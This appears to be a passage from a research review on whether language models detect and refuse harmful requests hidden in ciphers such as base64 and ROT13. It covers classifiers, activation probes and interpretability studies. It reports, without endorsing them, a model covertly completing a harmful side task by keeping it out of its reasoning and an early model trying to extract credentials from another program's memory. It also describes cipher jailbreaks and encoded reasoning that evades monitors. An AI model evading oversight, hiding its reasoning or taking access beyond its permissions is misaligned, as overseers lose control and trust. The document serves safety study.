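Developers who build detectors for real traffic have more data than academic researchers, but few report results in a form that answers this question. *Unread or Unenforced?* tested two classifiers that read a prompt's text, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts. Neither blocked any of the prompts in base64, but with look-alike letters Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 and WildGuard blocked 75. These figures are consistent with detection depending on whether a model can read the encoding, but they include no harmless encoded prompts for comparison.

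*OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes a detector that uses a model's internal representations to identify harmful prompts. Its training data contained some ciphers, and its test ciphers included base64, leetspeak and several alphabet shifts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the detector and some text classifiers detected.

| Detector | Widely used languages | Less widely used languages | Ciphers |
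|---|---|---|---|
| *OMNIGUARD* | 88% | 86% | 73% |
| AegisGuard, defensive version | 88% | 76% | 83% |
| AegisGuard, permissive version | 83% | 59% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% | 76% | 25% |

*OMNIGUARD* scores lower on ciphers (73%) than on unfamiliar human languages (86%), so ciphers are harder for it. But AegisGuard's score on ciphers nearly doubles from its permissive version to its defensive one, so a high score may mainly reflect how readily a classifier flags requests.

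Google has deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompt, at a layer halfway through the model, so separate results for encoded prompts would show whether a harm signal forms before the answer begins. However, the paper reports only one combined result for all the published jailbreaks it tested.

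On those jailbreaks, a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 70% of harmful requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, which uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed only 2.4%, although it was trained on no examples from the jailbreak set. The linear probe also missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, so it probably fails because harmless text dilutes the average. A harm signal can therefore be present at some tokens even when a simpler probe misses it. But Kramár and colleagues applied the jailbreaks only to harmful requests, so the selected probe might have detected signs of a jailbreak rather than harm.

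The same uncertainty affects the probe that Anthropic uses to monitor Claude. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic trains its input classifiers, separate models that read the prompt, to block certain ciphers. They trained the experimental version of the probe on labels from a classifier in this family, so the probe could have learned to treat a cipher as a sign of harm regardless of the message it encodes.

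The complete system, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic over a month. That is a low false-alarm rate, but ordinary traffic probably contains very few harmless requests in cipher. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. This is good evidence that the system works as a defence, but a system that blocked every request in cipher could do equally well against encoded requests.

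## What changes when the model writes out the decoded request

The meaning of an encoded request may emerge late, either in layers too deep to affect refusal or in later tokens, once the model has begun to write. Because the model processes its own decoded text like any other text, a harm signal that was missing at the end of the prompt could form partway through the reasoning or the answer. Some relevant studies record only what models write, while others measure activations during the writing.

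### A hidden word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed activation evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, on a partly encoded request. The request was in plain English except for the name of a weapon, which the model had to piece together from separate letters in a puzzle. The model wrote the word, began to explain how to make the weapon, and refused when it reached the next sentence.

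To trace the response, the researchers built a more interpretable stand-in for the model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million features. They identified which features contributed to each written token, then tested the main steps by changing features in the original model.

When the request was entirely in plain English, the weapon's name activated weapon features. These combined with the word "make" to activate features for a request to make the weapon, which then activated harmful-request features and led to a refusal. When the weapon's name was hidden, the same steps happened late and one at a time.

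| Point in the response | Signs of recognition | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | Letters found separately and never combined | Wrote the hidden word |
| On the hidden word | Two features related to harm or refusal, at about 30% and 10% of their plain-text peak | Began to restate the request |
| After restating the request | Features for making the weapon at about 80% of their plain-text level | Usually continued, with about a 5% chance of starting to refuse |
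| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features combined with new-sentence features | Refused |

At the first step, separate groups of features each raised the probability of one letter. Together they produced the right word, but the model had not represented that word before writing it. The model also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word, which is consistent with it choosing the letters separately.

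After writing the word, the model registered the topic but apparently not the request. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated, at the newly written word, a feature for making the weapon, using ten times the level it reached later in the response. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. When they activated features for the weapon in general, at a range of strengths, the probability of refusal rose to only about 6%.

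After the model wrote out the decoded request, it registered the harm almost as strongly as when the request was in plain text, but it usually kept helping. Once it had named a first ingredient, nearly every plausible continuation continued the list of ingredients until a comma or full stop. The need to stay grammatical and consistent seems to have delayed refusal until the sentence ended. The model was also somewhat more likely to keep helping when its response had no punctuation, which fits this explanation.

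The researchers also switched off the features that mark a new sentence. The model then continued to comply, but only if the change could also alter what its attention heads attended to. With attention held fixed, it still mostly refused, but without the word "However". The crucial step therefore seems to depend on attention, which this method does not trace.

The case study covers one prompt, and the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The stand-in model also misses part of the original model's computation, so the finding that the original model never combined the letters is less certain than the findings about features that did appear. A stronger model might combine the letters into the word before writing anything.

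### Decoding inside the reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the hidden word in its answer, so any harmful content that followed would go straight to the user. A reasoning model can decode the request first, in text that the user may never see. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an early example, in which a user sent the reasoning model o1 a ROT13 request for help avoiding the police and told it not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the first letters one by one, wrote out the request in English and compared it with OpenAI's policies. It then refused.

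OpenAI had trained the model for the last two steps. It first gave a model the relevant safety policy and collected reasoning that referred to it. It then removed the policy from these examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so that the model learned the policy's content and how to apply it. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good use of that reasoning, as scored by a second model that had access to the policies.

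The example is behavioural evidence that OpenAI chose as an illustration. The announcement reports stronger resistance to jailbreaks and fewer needless refusals of harmless plain-text prompts, but gives no separate rates for encoded requests. In its reasoning, o1 also treats the encoding as a sign that the user is trying to get around the policy. It may therefore have refused partly because of the format, and sending it a harmless ROT13 request with the same instructions would help show how much the format mattered.

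A model's written explanation also may not match the computation that produced its answer. In another case study by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, when its activations suggested that it was guessing.

Experiments on other models show that written reasoning affects refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four open models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts in plain text. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate passages of reasoning, then five answers from each passage. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, scores varied substantially less among answers from the same passage than among all answers to the same prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, the standard deviation among answers from the same passage averaged only 0.003.

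But writing out the request did not guarantee a refusal. In a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome on selected prompts where reasoning made the most difference. One opening described someone else asking how to commit a crime, and 15 continuations averaged 0.00. Another described the same crime as something the model was trying to work out, and the average was 0.98. The harmful content was in plain English both times, so a failure to read the request does not explain the model's compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome developed more gradually.

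### Refusal signals during reasoning

Activations recorded during the reasoning can show whether recognition of harm lasts until the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They used plain harmful requests and deceptive rewordings, and did not describe any as encoded.

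In poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are mostly fixed markers that close the reasoning. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in related models that reliably refuse. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3, had little or no drop.

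To look for the cause, the researchers ran the probe on each attention head's output separately. A small group of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score. Disabling a few per cent of heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Without the intervention, two of the models gave harmful answers to about 32% and 31% of the plain harmful requests. This is causal evidence that these heads help to prevent refusal. However, the intervention might also have made the models refuse more harmless requests, and the main results don't include refusal rates for those.

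The probe's name may be misleading, because the probe could have learned to detect harmful content as well as refusal, two signals that Zhao and colleagues separated. Its refusal examples came from a collection of harmful requests, while its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. A high score in the middle of the reasoning might therefore reflect an internal signal of harm without one of refusal.

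The experiment with opening sentences gives some support to that reading. Yin, Leong and colleagues found the late drop in the same Llama 8B model in which the first sentence often determined the outcome. If the first sentence already determines that the model will answer, a score that stays high until the end cannot be tracking whether it will answer. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different prompts. Applying the probe to the passages from the other study would test it.

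The late drop still matters for encoded requests because it means that a signal can be strong after the model has read plenty of text, yet have little effect on the answer. A similar test for encoded requests would record the harm and refusal signals at four points: the end of the encoded prompt, the end of the decoded request, the end of the reasoning and the first token of the answer. Detectors that use only the prompt would miss the last three. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes one such detector, which still worked on a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B but would not catch harmful intent that becomes clear only after extended reasoning. Monitoring activations during the reasoning is left for future work.

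### When the model works out the aim and still helps

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They tested the behaviour of 15 models on prompts in which no single part stated the harmful aim, so the models had to infer it from scattered information. The prompts used no cipher, but as with encoded requests, the harmful meaning was missing from the surface of the text. The results help to show how often models fail to recognise harm and how often they recognise it but don't refuse.

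When the prompt stated the harmful request outright, at least 95% of responses were safe on average, even in long contexts. When the model had to infer the aim, the average was 55% in short contexts and 42% in the longest. Any response short of full harmful help counted as safe, so these figures are not refusal rates. On matched harmless tasks, gpt-oss-20b inferred the aim correctly at least 95% of the time, so it probably didn't fail mostly because it couldn't put the information together.

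Fu and colleagues varied how much gpt-oss-20b reasoned before answering, and sorted the unsafe responses by what the reasoning contained. In some, the model pieced together the request's aim but did not identify it as harmful. In others, it gave a warning but complied anyway.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
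| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

More reasoning mainly reduced failures to identify harm, which fell by more than four fifths. Cases where the model warned about the harm but still complied only halved, so their share of unsafe responses rose from 22% at low effort to 43% at high effort. If decoding follows the same pattern, letting a model write out the request will fix many failures to recognise harm, and a larger share of the remaining failures will be cases where the model recognises the harm and helps anyway. The labels for these failures come from written reasoning, so they do not show whether the harm signal was strong in the activations.

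More reasoning does not help every model. When Yin, Leong and colleagues cut the reasoning short in poorly aligned models, refusals increased. The gpt-oss models were trained specifically to reason about safety, while the developers of the two DeepSeek-trained models don't document any such training. The benefit of writing more may therefore depend on what the model has learned to do with the text.

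### Reasoning that stays encoded

A model that writes out a request can read it back without decoding only if it writes in plain text. If it reasons in ROT13, each word returns to the first layer as cipher fragments, and the model has to decode the word again to use it.

Training can make reasoning in a cipher workable. Fang and Marks trained a model to reason in ROT13, and it answered questions such as which city is the capital of the state where a famous person was born. In its encoded reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. Prompting had failed with open models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku responded correctly to the same prompts. One of these asked for the capital of Hawaii, which requires almost no reasoning. *All Code, No Thought* found with maths problems that a model that can translate a cipher can't necessarily reason in it.

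Fang and Marks also tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the cipher. They used the logit lens to read a likely English word at each token, dropped repeats, and had a small language model turn the result into a paragraph. Keeping only high-confidence words noticeably improved the reconstruction. An outside monitor could therefore read some encoded reasoning from activations. The questions were all harmless, so the experiment does not show whether a harm signal appears with encoded words as it would with plain ones.

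OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring for oversight. For encoded requests, this may mean that a reasoning model tends to write out the decoded text even when the user would prefer that it didn't.

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, Anthropic tested whether a stronger model's written reasoning contained hidden information. It fine-tuned two copies of the base model on 9,000 maths solutions, one with the original reasoning and one with paraphrases. Paraphrasing should erase any information hidden in word choice or layout, but the copies performed about equally well, so the model seems to do its maths in ordinary language. This is behavioural evidence about codes a model might develop on its own, and it doesn't show how the model handles a user's cipher.

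The same document reports that when Claude Mythos Preview was told to carry out a harmful side task secretly, it succeeded without detection in 4–5% of attempts in the most realistic setting. It outperformed earlier models because it kept the side task out of its written reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore be incomplete, and a reasoning trace that never states the decoded request is poor evidence that the model has not decoded it.

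### Reading activations in frontier models

If a strong model can decode a request without writing it out, researchers need to read the meaning from its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that could do this. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a text description *z*, and a second copy turns *z* back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and ĥ, which rewards descriptions that preserve what the activation contains. The measure of success is

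variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance between *h* and ĥ) / (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal what a model represents well before the model writes it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and descriptions of their activations mentioned that language long before the first foreign word. The researchers also edited a description of the model planning a rhyme, converted it back into an activation, and used the difference to change the rhyme, which worked about half the time. This suggests that the descriptions capture at least some information that the model uses.

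A direct test for encoded requests would apply the method at the end of a base64 prompt, before the model writes anything. If descriptions of an encoded "bake a cake" mentioned baking, the model would have recovered the topic without writing it. The main danger is that descriptions can be partly invented. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they sometimes include details that are not in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually keep to the right theme. A description of a base64 prompt might therefore mention hacking only because encoded text often appears near that subject, so the test would need harmless encoded requests and undecodable strings as controls. The researchers have released trained versions for several open models, so outsiders could run this test.

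Some of Anthropic's published readings of its frontier models resemble the "unused" explanation, but they concern the model's own actions rather than encoded requests. In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory while features related to security risks and unsafe code were active. Anthropic reports that features of this kind made a forbidden action less likely in some contexts and more likely in others. An active harm-related feature therefore doesn't guarantee that a frontier model will refrain from harmful actions, even when the text is readable.

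### How far writing the request solves the problem

Writing out the decoded request is the most direct remedy for "read too late", because every layer can then process the request in plain words. It also helps with "not read" if the model can decode the text step by step but not in a single pass, as seems to have happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku. It doesn't help if the model decodes wrongly, as the small models that Maddula tested often did, because the model would then be processing its own incorrect text instead of the actual request.

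A weakened signal should usually grow stronger once the request is in plain words, but the Haiku case suggests that the model may need the whole request, not just its most alarming word. A reasoning model can decode everything before its answer begins, while a model that decodes in its answer may reveal harmful details before it reaches a point where it can refuse.

Writing out the decoded request helps least when the model already recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. It might still help if the model fails to act only because safety training never connected the encoded form to refusal, since the decoded request is plain text. But that text appears in the model's own turn, and Lindsey and colleagues found that general harmful-request features typically respond when a human makes a harmful request. In their case study, the features for making a weapon were somewhat weaker on the model's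 own words.

Researchers could place the same plain request either in the user's message or at the end of the model's decoding, then compare the harm signal, the refusal signal and the final answer. Matched harmless requests would show whether the model was reacting to the request's content or to its encoding. If the harm signal was equally strong in both places but refusals were rarer after decoding, the problem would lie in the link between the harm signal and refusal.

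Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that matter most for producing harmful answers, then sent the models 150 harmful requests in base64. The share of harmful answers fell from 20.9% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 17.8% to 3.1% in the 32B model. The models seem to use largely the same weights to produce harmful answers to base64 and plain-text requests, so a safeguard on those weights can work even when an encoded request triggers no refusal.
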